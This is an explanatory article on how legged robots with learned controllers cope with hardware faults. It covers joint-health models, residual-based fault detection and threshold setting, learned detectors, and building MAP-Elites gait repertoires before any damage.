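# How robots with learned controllers adapt to broken hardware

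## What a hardware fault does to a learned controller

A fault is a lasting change in a robot's hardware, such as a burned-out motor, a jammed gear or a broken-off leg, that alters the effect of its commands or the readings from its sensors. Engineers have traditionally dealt with faults by diagnosing the broken part and planning around it. Many recent robots, particularly legged ones, use controllers trained in simulation, usually for an intact body. Researchers have pursued three main ways to help these robots cope when their bodies change mid-task: storing a collection of different behaviours before any damage occurs, training the controller on simulated faults, and having the robot revise a model of its own body during use.

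The learned controller is called a policy, and it is a function from what the robot senses to what it commands. A useful example is Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot at the Italian Institute of Technology, which Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) used in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*. Each of Kyon's legs has three actuators (parts that turn a command into movement or force): one swings the hip sideways, one swings it forwards and backwards, and one bends the knee. That makes twelve joints. Fifty times a second the policy outputs a target angle for each joint. A much simpler controller then turns the targets into torque, in the manner of a spring with a damper:

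torque = 300 × (target angle − measured angle) − 10 × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second keeps it from overshooting. The joints move, the feet push on the ground, the body shifts, and new sensor readings go back to the policy. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rates as about 50 to 200 cycles a second for the policy and 200 to 1,000 for the actuator controllers beneath it.

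Most of those readings are proprioceptive, meaning they describe the robot's own joints and motion, not its surroundings. Encoders measure joint angles, and an inertial measurement unit measures how the body turns and accelerates. Kyon's policy also receives its own previous command, but no signal that a joint has broken.

Policies of this kind come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts the policy to increase that reward. The training happens in a simulator, which computes how a body with given masses, joints and motors will move. Gravina and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated copies of Kyon in parallel, in episodes of up to 20 seconds, so one full-length round simulates about 45 hours of walking. They included motor faults in the training. The simpler case is a policy trained only on intact simulated bodies.

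### The main faults

A locked joint stays at or near one angle because a gear has broken or the transmission has jammed. The leg can still bear weight, but if the knee cannot bend, the leg is too long to swing forward cleanly.

When a motor loses all power, it produces no torque and the joint swings freely under gravity and any other load, so an unpowered knee folds as soon as the leg takes weight. In simulation, Gravina and colleagues found that knee faults were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot Kyon often switched to walking on three legs. But after a hip fault, the damaged leg could still help with balance through its remaining joints.

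A weakened motor delivers a fraction of the torque it should. If a knee supporting part of the body's weight lags 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) behind its target, the formula above gives a torque of 30 newton-metres for an intact motor. A motor at 60% strength supplies only 18 at that lag, so the knee sags until the lag reaches about 0.17 radian and the torque returns to 30. The spring-like controller therefore compensates for part of the weakness without any learning, but the robot stands lower.

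With a constant offset, the joint keeps its full strength but settles at a fixed distance from every target. A bent linkage can cause this.

A shortened or missing limb can leave the motors unaffected. Every joint may follow its commands exactly while the foot reaches the ground late or never.

Sensor faults corrupt the readings and therefore the movement. If a knee encoder reads 0.2 radian too high, the spring-like controller moves the knee until the reading matches the target, which leaves the real knee 0.2 radian too low. The reading then looks normal, so evidence of the fault has to come from elsewhere, such as a lean in the robot's body.

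### The joint-health model and what it leaves out

Researchers often describe a damaged motor by a single multiplier. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and write

executed command = joint health × command

A health value of 1 means the joint is sound, and 0 means its commands have no effect. For robots controlled through target angles, such as Kyon, the command is the offset from a default posture. If the policy outputs 0.5 radian for a knee whose health is 0.6, the knee's target moves by 0.3 radian. The model's strength is that it covers partial faults, whereas an older yes-or-no label would treat a joint that still has most of its use as dead.

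The table applies three commands to one joint under different faults. The numbers are illustrative, in radians from the default posture.

| Condition | Command +0.5 | Command 0 | Command −0.5 | Health value that fits all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Weakened | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Command has no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant offset of +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.3 | none |
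| Reversed wire | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | none (it would have to be −1) |
| Jammed at +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | none |

The model multiplies each command by a health value from 0 to 1, so it cannot represent a joint that moves away from its default posture when the command is zero. It also cannot represent a reversed wire, which needs a negative multiplier. The closest permitted value is 0, and a robot that acted on it would stop using a motor that still has its full strength, even though flipping the sign of the command would make the motor work correctly again.

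The offset is easier to misdiagnose. Given the command −0.5, the joint goes to −0.3, exactly as a joint with health 0.6 would. A program that estimated health from a stretch of movement with mostly negative commands could therefore arrive at 0.6 with a very good fit. A command of +0.5 would then take the joint to +0.7 instead of the predicted +0.3.

The multiplier's effect also depends on where it is applied in the control loop. Gravina and colleagues multiply the torque, so zero gives a free-swinging joint. Zhang and colleagues, who simulate legged robots in Isaac Lab, multiply the target's distance from the default posture. A health of zero leaves the target at the default angle, and a working motor holds the joint there, which is physically closer to a locked joint than to a dead motor. The two papers' results for "complete failure" are therefore about different faults. Zhang and colleagues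 tested only in simulation and leave joint locking, response delays and combined sensor and actuator faults to future work.

### Why the intact robot's policy fails

During training, a policy learns to choose the commands in each state that lead to rewarded outcomes. After a hardware fault, the same command in the same state leads to a different outcome.

Each error changes the state from which the policy computes its next command, so errors that would seldom matter alone build up over the fifty commands it issues each second. Suppose Kyon's front left knee drops to 60% strength while that leg supports the body. The knee sags and the body dips at that corner. A fiftieth of a second later, the policy receives readings of a leaning body and outputs the correction that worked in training, which may well be a harder push from the front left leg. The knee delivers only 60% of that push, but the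 other three legs have already received commands suited to a body levelled by the full push. The next state is therefore further from anything that occurred in training.

Feedback absorbs small faults. Engineers commonly vary the simulated body at random during training, which is called domain randomisation, so that the policy tolerates differences between the simulator and the real machine. Gravina and colleagues varied the stiffness of each joint by up to 20% either way, so a slightly weak motor would be similar to conditions in training, even if training included no deliberate faults. But Frey and colleagues point out that domain randomisation makes the policy an average solution that suits no particular body best.

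The intact robot's policy fails under larger faults. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated runs, five of the twelve joints of a Unitree Go2, a small commercial four-legged robot, lost strength after 1.5 seconds. The ordinary policy lost its balance, while a policy that received an estimate of each joint's health kept walking. Across all their test conditions on flat ground, the ordinary policy averaged a return (total reward per run) of 12.37, while the policy with health estimates averaged 36.07. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, with six to eight degraded joints, the figures were 3.94 and 40.50. Both policies controlled robots with the same damage, so much of the ordinary policy's loss came from poor control rather than from the hardware.

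### Why the robot cannot simply learn again

The first obstacle to retraining a controller on the damaged robot is time. Frey and colleagues describe a typical walking policy as the product of thousands of hours of simulated experience, and a physical robot would have to walk nonstop for about six weeks to gather one thousand hours. Some learning methods need less data, but Frey and colleagues judge that these have not yet proved effective for legged locomotion. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) noted in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* that the methods of the day that could learn without interruption typically took a few hundred samples even to learn to move a three-jointed arm to points on a plane.

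Most methods have to interrupt the robot after every attempt to return it to the same starting position. This is easy for an arm bolted to a table but nearly impossible for a walking robot stranded in a damaged building. The choice of what to try must also take the robot's surroundings into account. For example, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues note that a robot facing a wall should not try a new way of walking forwards.

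Wear can also damage the robot, but falls are the greater danger because a robot learning a policy from scratch falls constantly. *Design of Q8bot* (2025) tested both on a miniature four-legged robot. A single leg on a test rig made more than 5,000 jumps in five hours without damage to its motors or gearboxes. When the designers dropped the whole robot with its motors on, gearboxes began to break at 75 cm. A bad landing was clearly worse for that robot than long use, and a robot of Kyon's weight would land with far more energy.

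Moving the retraining back into the simulator would avoid these problems, but someone would first have to diagnose the damage and add it to the simulation. An accurate diagnosis needs sensors in the right places, and more complex robots need more of them. For damage that nobody anticipated, there may be no suitable sensor or ready-made simulation.

### Redundancy and its limits

Recovery is possible because many robots have more joints or limbs than a task requires, so they can do it in more than one way. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues add a second condition, that behaviours which do not use the damaged part should turn out much the same on the damaged robot as on the intact one. They found support for both in experiments with highly redundant machines such as legged robots, but say that the assumption does not always hold.

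Redundancy varies with the body. A six-legged robot that loses a leg can lift another while the remaining four form a broad base. Kyon, a four-legged robot, has only three usable legs after a knee fault. When it lifts one, the remaining two feet span only a line, so it can no longer keep its weight safely above its feet and has to balance by moving. In simulation, its gait after such a fault alternated between two feet and one foot on the ground. When only one foot is down, that leg supports the whole 68 kg body, compared with 17 kg per leg when the robot stands evenly on all four.

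Redundancy runs out when the remaining motors cannot supply the torque that a task demands, because no change of gait will then complete the task. If all twelve joints have a health of zero, every command produces the same executed command, so all policies perform equally. The limit usually depends on the task. A robot that can no longer climb stairs may still cross a level floor, or at least lie down without falling on someone.

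Experiments seldom show exactly where this limit lies. Zhang and colleagues had a simulated seven-jointed arm stack cubes with one to four of its joints degraded, and their best policy succeeded in 27.4% of attempts. Some of the failed attempts probably had no solution, while in others the policy may have missed one. The success rate doesn't show how many failures were of each kind.

### How often robots fail in the field

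The most systematic figures on robot failures in the field are about twenty years old. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on 10 studies and 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle in search and rescue or military use, including the rescue response at the World Trade Center and two years of regular work by 13 robots. In a related thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), Carlson put the mean time between failures at 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counts as a failure. This figure covers more than hardware faults, because her classification includes human error and weak radio links were a frequent complaint. The most common sources of physical failure were the control system and the effectors (the parts that act on the surroundings).

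Legged robots also broke down at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, where robots attempted disaster-response tasks such as driving a vehicle and using tools. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues report that people had to rescue many of them after hardware failures. They also cite a report by Atkeson's team that its Atlas humanoid ran for hours or at most days between failures.

Hardware has improved since. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) judged four-legged platforms mature after five campaigns in forests, through mud, branches and undergrowth. The longest recent record comes from a manufacturer, Figure AI, whose *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports an 11-month deployment of its Figure 02 humanoid with more than 1,250 hours of running time. Carlson's rates would predict roughly 60 to 200 failures in that many hours. Assembly Magazine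 quotes the company as reporting "minimal hardware failures", but the statement gives no count to compare with that estimate.

The forearm was the part of the Figure 02 robot that broke most often. heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* attributes the problem to heat and to a circuit board that relayed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure's engineers later removed the board from the design. A fault in such a board can stop commands from reaching a motor that still works.

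Even rare failures are expensive in a factory. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* calculates that 99% reliability means about five hours of downtime a month, and cites an industry estimate that a stopped production line costs tens of thousands of dollars per minute.

To keep working through a fault, a robot must therefore do three things. It must detect that something has changed, typically by comparing its measured motion with a model's prediction. It must choose a response that the damaged body can carry out. And it must recognise when it can trust neither its estimate of the damage nor its chosen response, so that it can stop, lie down or hand over to a person. A robot can succeed at the first task and still fail at the third. In the case of the joint with the constant offset, it could correctly detect a change but mistake the offset for a weak motor with a health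 of 0.6, respond accordingly, and send the leg the wrong way at the next step.

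## Noticing that something has broken

Engineers divide fault diagnosis into three tasks. Detection establishes that something has changed, isolation finds the responsible part, and identification measures how much of its function remains. Suppose again that Kyon's front left knee drops to 60% of its strength. A monitor detects the fault by raising an alarm, isolates it by picking out that knee from the twelve joints, and identifies it by estimating the joint's health at about 0.6.

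A method can be good at detecting faults but poor at isolating them. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* (2025) reports 980 trials in which one joint of a simulated seven-jointed arm locked. At thresholds with a false-alarm rate of 1–5%, the paper's main method detected 82–83% of the faults. A simple baseline, which measured how far each sensor reading lay from its usual value, detected 74–82%. But the baseline identified the locked joint in 41% of cases, against 79.5% for the main method.

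How much a robot must diagnose depends on how it will respond. To stop, it only has to detect a fault. To limp in a way that spares a damaged leg, it must identify which leg is damaged, and to compensate for a weak joint by asking for more torque, it must estimate how weak the joint is. Zhang and colleagues estimate joint health for this last purpose.

### Predicting, measuring and comparing

Model-based detection compares the robot's measured motion with the motion predicted by a model of its intact body. The difference is called the residual. The following steps apply this method to Kyon as it stands still with a knee at 60% strength.

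1. The model predicts the reading. The knee must supply 30 newton-metres to hold up its share of the body, and an intact motor supplies that torque when the knee lags 0.1 radian behind its target.
2. The encoder measures a lag of about 0.167 radian.
3. The monitor subtracts one from the other, which leaves a residual of 0.067 radian, or about 4 degrees. In terms of torque, the controller is asking for 50 newton-metres where the model accounts for only 30.
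4. The monitor compares the residual with a threshold. If the lag on the intact robot normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 radian, a threshold of 0.03 would seldom give a false alarm, and 0.067 is well above it.

A moving leg needs a fuller model, because some of the torque goes into accelerating it. Robots seldom measure joint acceleration directly, and calculating it from successive speed readings amplifies their noise. *CARO* (2026) avoids the problem on a four-legged robot with a momentum observer. A joint's momentum is its inertia multiplied by its speed, and a torque changes that momentum at a known rate. The observer can therefore compare the momentum that the commanded torques should have produced with the momentum calculated from measured joint angles and speeds. Any discrepancy is a torque that the model cannot explain. The observer's estimate of this residual follows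 the equation

rate of change of estimate = L × (true residual − estimate)

where L is a gain that the designer sets. With L at 10 per second, the estimate covers 63% of a sudden change within a tenth of a second and 95% within three tenths. A higher gain gives a faster response but lets through more noise.

### Setting the threshold

Sensor noise and errors in the model make the residual vary even when nothing has broken. A low threshold therefore produces false alarms, and a high one misses faults or detects them late.

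Suppose residuals arrive 50 times a second and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault shifts the mean to 1. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever a single reading exceeds 3, each reading from the intact robot has a 1 in 741 chance of triggering it, so a false alarm occurs about every 15 seconds. After the fault, the chance rises to 1 in 44, and the monitor takes about 0.9 seconds on average to detect the fault.

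Averaging improves on this, because the noise in different readings partly cancels out while the shift remains. The average of 25 readings, taken over half a second, has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2. With separate half-second averages and a threshold of 0.6, a false alarm occurs about every 6 minutes, and the monitor catches the fault in 98% of windows. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the time between false alarms to about 41 hours. The monitor then catches the fault in only 69% of windows, but it checks again half a second later.

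These intervals matter because real faults are rare. At Carlson's rate of one failure every 6 to 20 hours, a monitor that raises a false alarm every 6 minutes would raise roughly 60 to 200 of them for each real failure, and an operator would soon learn to ignore it.

The figures also assume that the readings are independent, meaning that a high reading doesn't make the next one more likely to be high. Residuals on real robots often aren't independent. *ADAPT* (2026), for example, describes an observer that runs at 50 Hz on a physical humanoid robot and smooths the raw residual before the policy uses it. Smoothing spreads each error over several readings. An observer with a gain of 10 per second has a similar effect, giving successive readings at 50 Hz a correlation of about 0.8 even when the raw noise is independent.

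If single readings still have a standard deviation of 1 but a correlation of 0.8, the half-second averages have a standard deviation of about 0.54 instead of 0.2. Averaging the 25 readings then reduces noise only about as much as averaging three or four independent ones. The time between false alarms falls from 41 hours to about 10 seconds at a threshold of 0.9, and from 6 minutes to about 4 seconds at 0.6.

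Designers can avoid the assumption by setting the threshold from recordings of the intact robot. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, did this for a monitor that detects sensor faults on a simulated Unitree Go2. They ran 128 fault-free episodes of up to 20 seconds, with and without sensor noise, and set the threshold for each noise condition at the highest value the alarm statistic reached. The monitor raised no alarms in 64 further fault-free episodes, but those amount to only about 21 minutes of walking. The paper's 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 5.7% of episodes, which would still allow a false alarm about every six minutes.

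### Adding up small changes

A threshold on single readings or separate averages discards everything it learned from readings just below the limit. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + r(t) − k)

Here r(t) is the latest residual, k is an allowance subtracted from each residual, and S starts at zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Designers usually set k to half the shift they want to catch, so k is 0.5 for a shift of 1. Each residual then lowers S by 0.5 on average while the robot is intact, though the maximum keeps S from going below zero, and raises it by 0.5 on average after the fault. Residuals of 1.2, 0.1, 1.9 and 0.8 would take S from zero to 0.7, 0.3, 1.7 and 2.0, even though no single residual comes near a threshold of 3.

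For the independent residuals in the example above, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 19 seconds and a detection delay of about 0.2 seconds when h is 5. The corresponding figures for the threshold of 3 on single readings are 15 seconds and 0.9 seconds. With h at 14, the approximation gives a false alarm about every 43 hours and an average delay of a little under 0.6 seconds. The half-second averages with a threshold of 0.9 have almost the same false-alarm rate but take nearly 0.9 seconds, partly because a fault usually begins in the middle of a window. This test detects only increases, so a monitor needs a second running total to catch decreases. Correlated noise also causes extra false alarms with this test, because a run of high readings can push the total over the limit.

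The test works best on changes that last. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) distinguishes abrupt faults, which appear suddenly, from incipient ones, which grow slowly, and intermittent ones, which come and go. A slowly weakening motor eventually pushes the total up for good. A loose connector that fails for a tenth of a second at a time adds only about 2.5 to the total over five bad readings, which drains away in the next tenth of a second. With h at 5, the test could miss such a fault for a long time.

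### Different causes with similar residuals

A large residual shows that the model's prediction was wrong, but the robot's hardware may be fine. In the example of Kyon's knee, the monitor found a residual of 20 newton-metres. A motor at 60% strength would produce this residual by delivering only 30 of the 50 newton-metres that the controller commands. But a payload strapped to the body could raise the load on the knee from 30 to 50 newton-metres, and an intact motor would then also settle 0.167 radian behind its target. While the robot stands still, the knee's residual is the same in both cases.

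Mud can cause a similar residual by resisting the foot as the leg pulls it free. An encoder that reads too high can also cause one. The controller then leaves the knee more bent than the reading indicates, and a bent leg needs more torque to support the body than the model predicts. The causes differ mainly in when the residual appears. The table shows the pattern to expect at one knee.

| Cause | Walking | Standing still | Leg lifted clear and knee moved | Knee moved gently to its end stop |
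| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak motor | residual | residual | residual that grows with the command | correct angle |
| Payload on the body | residual | residual | little or none | correct angle |
| Mud around the foot | residual | little or none | little or none | correct angle |
| Encoder reads too high | residual | residual | little or none | wrong angle |

Sometimes the controller can compensate without knowing the cause. *Disturbance Estimation of Legged Robots* (2025) treats missing motor torque in the same way as an outside force on the robot. The experimenters halved the torque of the right rear knee on a real Unitree A1, another small four-legged robot. With the observer running, the body stayed closer to its intended height and angles as the robot went from standing to stepping in place. This approach works while the motor has strength in reserve. Increasing the torque might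 be harmless when the robot is carrying a payload, but if the motor is weak because it is overheating, the extra torque will heat it further.

An extra sensor can also help distinguish between possible faults. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a four-rotor drone that combines measured motor speeds with estimates of the drone's motion. Each rotor's thrust is normally proportional to the square of its speed. If a motor stops, its speed reading shows the failure directly. If the propeller comes off, the motor can keep spinning normally, so the monitor has to detect that the thrust expected at that speed is missing.

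### Making a test movement

In active diagnosis, a robot chooses a movement that each possible cause would affect differently, rather than waiting for informative readings. Kyon could shift its weight, lift the suspect leg and command 10 newton-metres of torque at the knee. A motor at 60% strength would fall 4 newton-metres short. If the problem were instead a payload on the body, the lifted knee would show no shortfall.

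The test can separate the two only if this difference is large enough relative to the noise. If single readings vary with a standard deviation of 5 newton-metres, a difference of 4 newton-metres is hard to see. Averaging 25 independent readings, which takes half a second of movement, reduces the standard deviation to 1 newton-metre, so the two predictions are then four standard deviations apart. A good test movement therefore has a large predicted difference between the remaining candidates. One movement may not be enough. For example, a robot that can't tell a payload from mud by lifting its leg can do so by standing still.

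Test movements interrupt the task and can cause damage. Lifting one of Kyon's legs raises the average load on each of the others from 17 kg to about 23 kg. If the robot lifts a healthy leg by mistake, some of the extra weight falls on the damaged one and may bring the robot down. Driving a jammed joint harder could also break its gears. A test is safe only if the robot can survive it under every explanation it has not ruled out.

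Some robots don't have time for a test. Zhou and colleagues explain that after a rotor failure, a drone still flying with its original controller can enter a state it cannot recover from if diagnosis takes too long. They also note that many earlier studies avoided the problem by giving the controller the failure information in advance.

### Waiting for performance to fall

A cruder trigger depends only on how well the robot performs its task, not on the state of its body. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used this trigger in Intelligent Trial and Error, a method that searches a prepared collection of behaviours for one that still works. They designed the method to avoid the expense and limits of self-diagnosis. The search starts when performance drops by a certain amount, and they wrote that the simplest option is for the user to specify that amount.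 They left to later work how to set it automatically and what happens when the search starts too early.

The choice of performance level that triggers a search can matter. With its standard hand-designed gait, the six-legged robot walked at 0.24 metres per second when intact and only 0.03 to 0.05 after four kinds of serious leg damage. Almost any sensible level would have caught those cases. But with a makeshift repair to one leg, the robot managed 0.12 metres per second, half its normal speed, so a search would have started if the user had set the level slightly above half but not if it was slightly below.

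The measurement takes time and can be wrong. Cully and colleagues scored each gait by how far the robot moved in five seconds, which software calculated from depth camera data. The median error was about 2%, but the calculated distance was occasionally far too short, and one such error could start an unnecessary search. When they ran the search on the undamaged robot, it took a median of 24 seconds and three trials. That is a short interruption on a clear floor, but trying unfamiliar gaits at the top of a staircase would be dangerous.

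Performance can also drop because the robot is walking uphill or through mud. Starting a search in response isn't necessarily a mistake for Intelligent Trial and Error, because Cully and colleagues found in simulation that its search could also find faster gaits for an undamaged robot on a slope. If a system instead responds by calling a technician, the alarm is a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues held back 64 fault-free episodes for testing, many of which included pushes or sensor noise, and the robot failed their walking standard in 29. Their monitor raised no alarm in any of those 29, whereas a trigger set at that walking standard would have reported a fault in every one.

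The opposite error occurs when a redundant robot loses a part that its current task barely uses. The robot still performs normally, so it doesn't detect the fault until a task requires that part.

### Learned detectors

A neural network can learn what normal readings look like without hand-written equations of motion. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Their data came from 170 trials of a physical four-legged Minitaur robot pronking, a gait in which all the legs push off together. Each sample contained one leg's position, its speed and the currents in two hip motors, and the network compressed these four measurements to two numbers. Because the network had trained only on the intact robot, it reconstructed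 readings from a damaged robot badly. They used the reconstruction error as the residual and set the threshold at the mean training error plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

The detector flagged 99.89% of samples after the loss of the left front leg and 96.86% after the loss of the right front leg. It also flagged 15.6% and 17.5% of samples from the intact robot. Stewart-Height and colleagues had chosen a threshold that favoured catching damage over avoiding false flags. At 60 samples a second, the robot would produce nine or ten false flags per second of healthy movement. It could reduce them by waiting until most samples over a longer period exceeded the threshold, unless false flags tended to come in long runs. The analysis took less than two minutes to point to a damaged limb, but it used recorded data, so it doesn't show how quickly a robot monitoring itself would detect damage.

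Other detectors learn from labelled faults in simulation. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, trained one for a Go2 carrying a robotic arm. It uses a tenth of a second of leg readings to estimate the probability that each of the twelve leg joints is faulty. In one test where a different joint failed every second, it settled on the correct joint about 0.05 seconds after each failure, or two to three control steps. An output of 0.6 means a 60% chance that the joint is faulty, not that it has 60% of its strength, so the network isolates faults without identifying their severity.

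That information helped the controller. In simulation, when one leg joint lost all its power, the robot survived an average of 80.8% of trials with the detector and 52.5% when the leg policy ran without it. Zhong and colleagues also ran the complete controller on the physical robot. Still, a short timeline of failures cannot show how often the detector would raise a false alarm during hours of walking without a fault.

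Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, trained a classifier to choose between four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. It reads a history of measurements because, they note, a single measurement cannot always reveal a failed actuator. They tested the whole system on a physical Go2, which dragged itself across flat ground with both hind legs switched off and later crossed rocks on three legs. These runs suggest the classifier worked well enough to keep the robot moving, but they report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. Switched-off motors may also be easier to detect than other faults. Zhou and colleagues point out that, on drones, physical damage to a propeller or motor arm is harder to diagnose than a motor stopped by software.

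Good results in simulation can be difficult to check on hardware. Prabhakaran and colleagues trained a network to predict falls of Digit, a 1.6-metre two-legged robot, using pushes to imitate the effect of faults. In simulation, the network responded 0.42 seconds after a dangerous push and raised no false alarms. On the physical robot, it predicted a fall after four of eight sudden pushes and three of six gradual ones. The team had no force sensor to record when each push began, so they could not measure the response time. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because each predicted fall activated a recovery controller and nobody could tell whether the robot would have fallen without it.

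A short detection delay means little if the detector raises many false alarms, because an alarm that is already on when a failure begins counts as having no delay. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) reports delays below 3 milliseconds for two types of task failure, but the overall detection scores for those types were fairly low, probably because of false alarms. In live use, changing the robot's starting pose was enough to set off false alarms.

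Waiting for more evidence delays the correction, and the harm from this is clearest in the simulated tests by Ziegler and colleagues. Their monitor checks for persistently unusual behaviour over five one-second windows, so it cannot act until almost 5.5 seconds into an episode. It detected the sensor fault in 454 of 640 faulty episodes, nearly always at that first opportunity. It then identified one sensor as faulty and corrected its readings, and the robot met the walking standard in 382 episodes, up from 259 without correction. When the same method diagnosed each fault from earlier recordings and corrected the sensor from the start, the robot met the standard in 429.

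## Building a repertoire of behaviours before any damage

Detecting a fault is of little use unless the robot has another way of moving. One approach is to find many ways of moving before anything breaks and store each with a record of how well it performed. This collection is called a repertoire.

A single best gait is a poor substitute for a repertoire. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot had a hand-designed tripod gait, which became almost useless after serious leg damage. In a tripod gait, three legs support the body and push it forward while the other three swing, and then the groups swap. If one leg breaks off, the body loses a corner of its support for half of every cycle, when that leg's group is on the ground. Small changes to the timing don't help, because the altered gait still relies on all six legs.

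Storing the thousand fastest gaits might not help a damaged robot much, since most of them could be near-copies of the fastest. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that search algorithms tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions, even with measures to encourage variety. Novelty Search, an older method, selects only for difference and ignores performance. Quality-diversity methods look for many different solutions, each the best found of its kind. They can therefore keep a gait that barely uses the middle left leg, even if it is half as fast as the best gait overall.

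### The MAP-Elites algorithm

The 2015 hexapod work used a quality-diversity method called MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). The designer supplies a controller with adjustable parameters, a measure of performance and a behaviour descriptor, which is a short list of numbers describing the behaviour the controller produces. Dividing the range of each number into levels gives a grid of cells, each of which can hold one controller. The algorithm then runs as follows.

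1. Start with an empty grid.
2. Generate a controller with random parameters.
3. Run it on a simulated robot.
4. Calculate the behaviour descriptor from the simulated movement, which determines the controller's cell.
5. Calculate its performance, such as its walking speed.
6. If the cell is empty, or if its current controller performed worse, store the new controller and its performance there. Otherwise discard the new controller.
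7. After an initial batch of random controllers, pick a filled cell at random, copy its controller and change some of the copy's parameters at random.
8. Put the copy through steps 3 to 6, then return to step 7 until the computing budget runs out.

Each controller has to be simulated before it can be assigned to a cell, because the robot's behaviour can't be predicted from the parameters alone. Many different parameter settings can also lead to the same cell. Mouret and Clune point out that if designers could write down a controller for any cell they wanted, they could search the grid exhaustively.

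In step 7, the algorithm is equally likely to pick any filled cell, so it copies slow gaits as often as fast ones. A copy can also land in a different cell from its original, so a good gait for one cell may come from a controller stored in another.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a four-legged robot's descriptor has two numbers: the average share of time that its front feet touch the ground, and the same for its hind feet. Each number is classed as low (below a third), middle or high (above two thirds), which makes nine cells. The random batch produces gaits A, B and C, and copying produces D, E and F.

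| Gait | Origin | Front contact | Hind contact | Speed (m/s) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | stored |
| B | random | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.08 | stored |
| C | random | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.05 | stored |
| D | copy of A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.12 | replaces B |
| E | copy of A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.17 | discarded, because A is faster |
| F | copy of D | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.03 | fills an empty cell |

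The map now looks like this:

| | Hind contact low | Hind contact middle | Hind contact high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Front contact low** | empty | empty | C, 0.05 |
| **Front contact middle** | empty | A, 0.20 | empty |
| **Front contact high** | F, 0.03 | D, 0.12 | empty |

The algorithm discards E and keeps F, even though E is more than five times as fast, because E is only a slower version of a gait already in the map. F is the only gait that mostly keeps the hind feet off the ground, so it may be the best starting point if a hind leg breaks. Later copies of F may also be faster.

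Some cells may stay empty permanently. To fill the cell with low contact for both pairs of feet, a robot would have to spend most of its time in the air or slide on its belly, and its motors may not be able to do either at a useful speed. Other cells have a solution that the search never finds, so an empty cell doesn't show whether a solution exists.

### The 2015 hexapod map

Cully and colleagues built their map for a robot with 18 motors, three in each leg. Its controllers are simpler than the policies described so far because they use no sensor readings. They repeat a fixed pattern of joint angles once a second. Two joints in each leg each follow their own pattern, set by three parameters: how far the joint swings, when in the cycle it moves, and what share of the cycle it spends in its higher position. The third joint moves opposite to the second to keep the lower leg vertical. A controller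 for all six legs therefore has 36 parameters.

Each parameter can take 21 values, which allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ controllers. The algorithm generated the first 400 at random. After that, it copied existing controllers, giving each parameter a 5% chance of receiving a new random value. A typical copy differed from its original in one or two parameters, and about one in six was identical.

The descriptor had six numbers, each giving the share of time that one foot touched the ground. The simulator checked the feet every 30 milliseconds during a five-second walk and averaged the results. Each number took one of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Performance was the distance covered, as on the physical robot.

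Building one map took 40 million simulated evaluations and about two weeks on a 16-core computer, and produced about 13,000 gaits. The simulated walks add up to more than six years of movement, but the results take up little space. Each gait has 36 parameters, so together they come to fewer than half a million numbers. The team had to build the map only once for each robot design and didn't need the robot's own computer to do it.

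To test whether copying good gaits helped, Cully and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with a search that generated every controller at random and kept the best for each cell. After 20 million evaluations, MAP-Elites had filled 83% of the cells and random search 55%. The MAP-Elites gaits were also faster. They averaged 0.22 metres per second, compared with 0.06 for random search, and the fastest reached 0.40, compared with 0.21.

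In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue that the best solutions for different cells probably have many things in common, so they occupy a small part of the space of possible parameters. A copy of any good gait starts inside that part, whereas a random controller usually starts outside it. They also note that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations, and they try to use this clustering to reduce the number.

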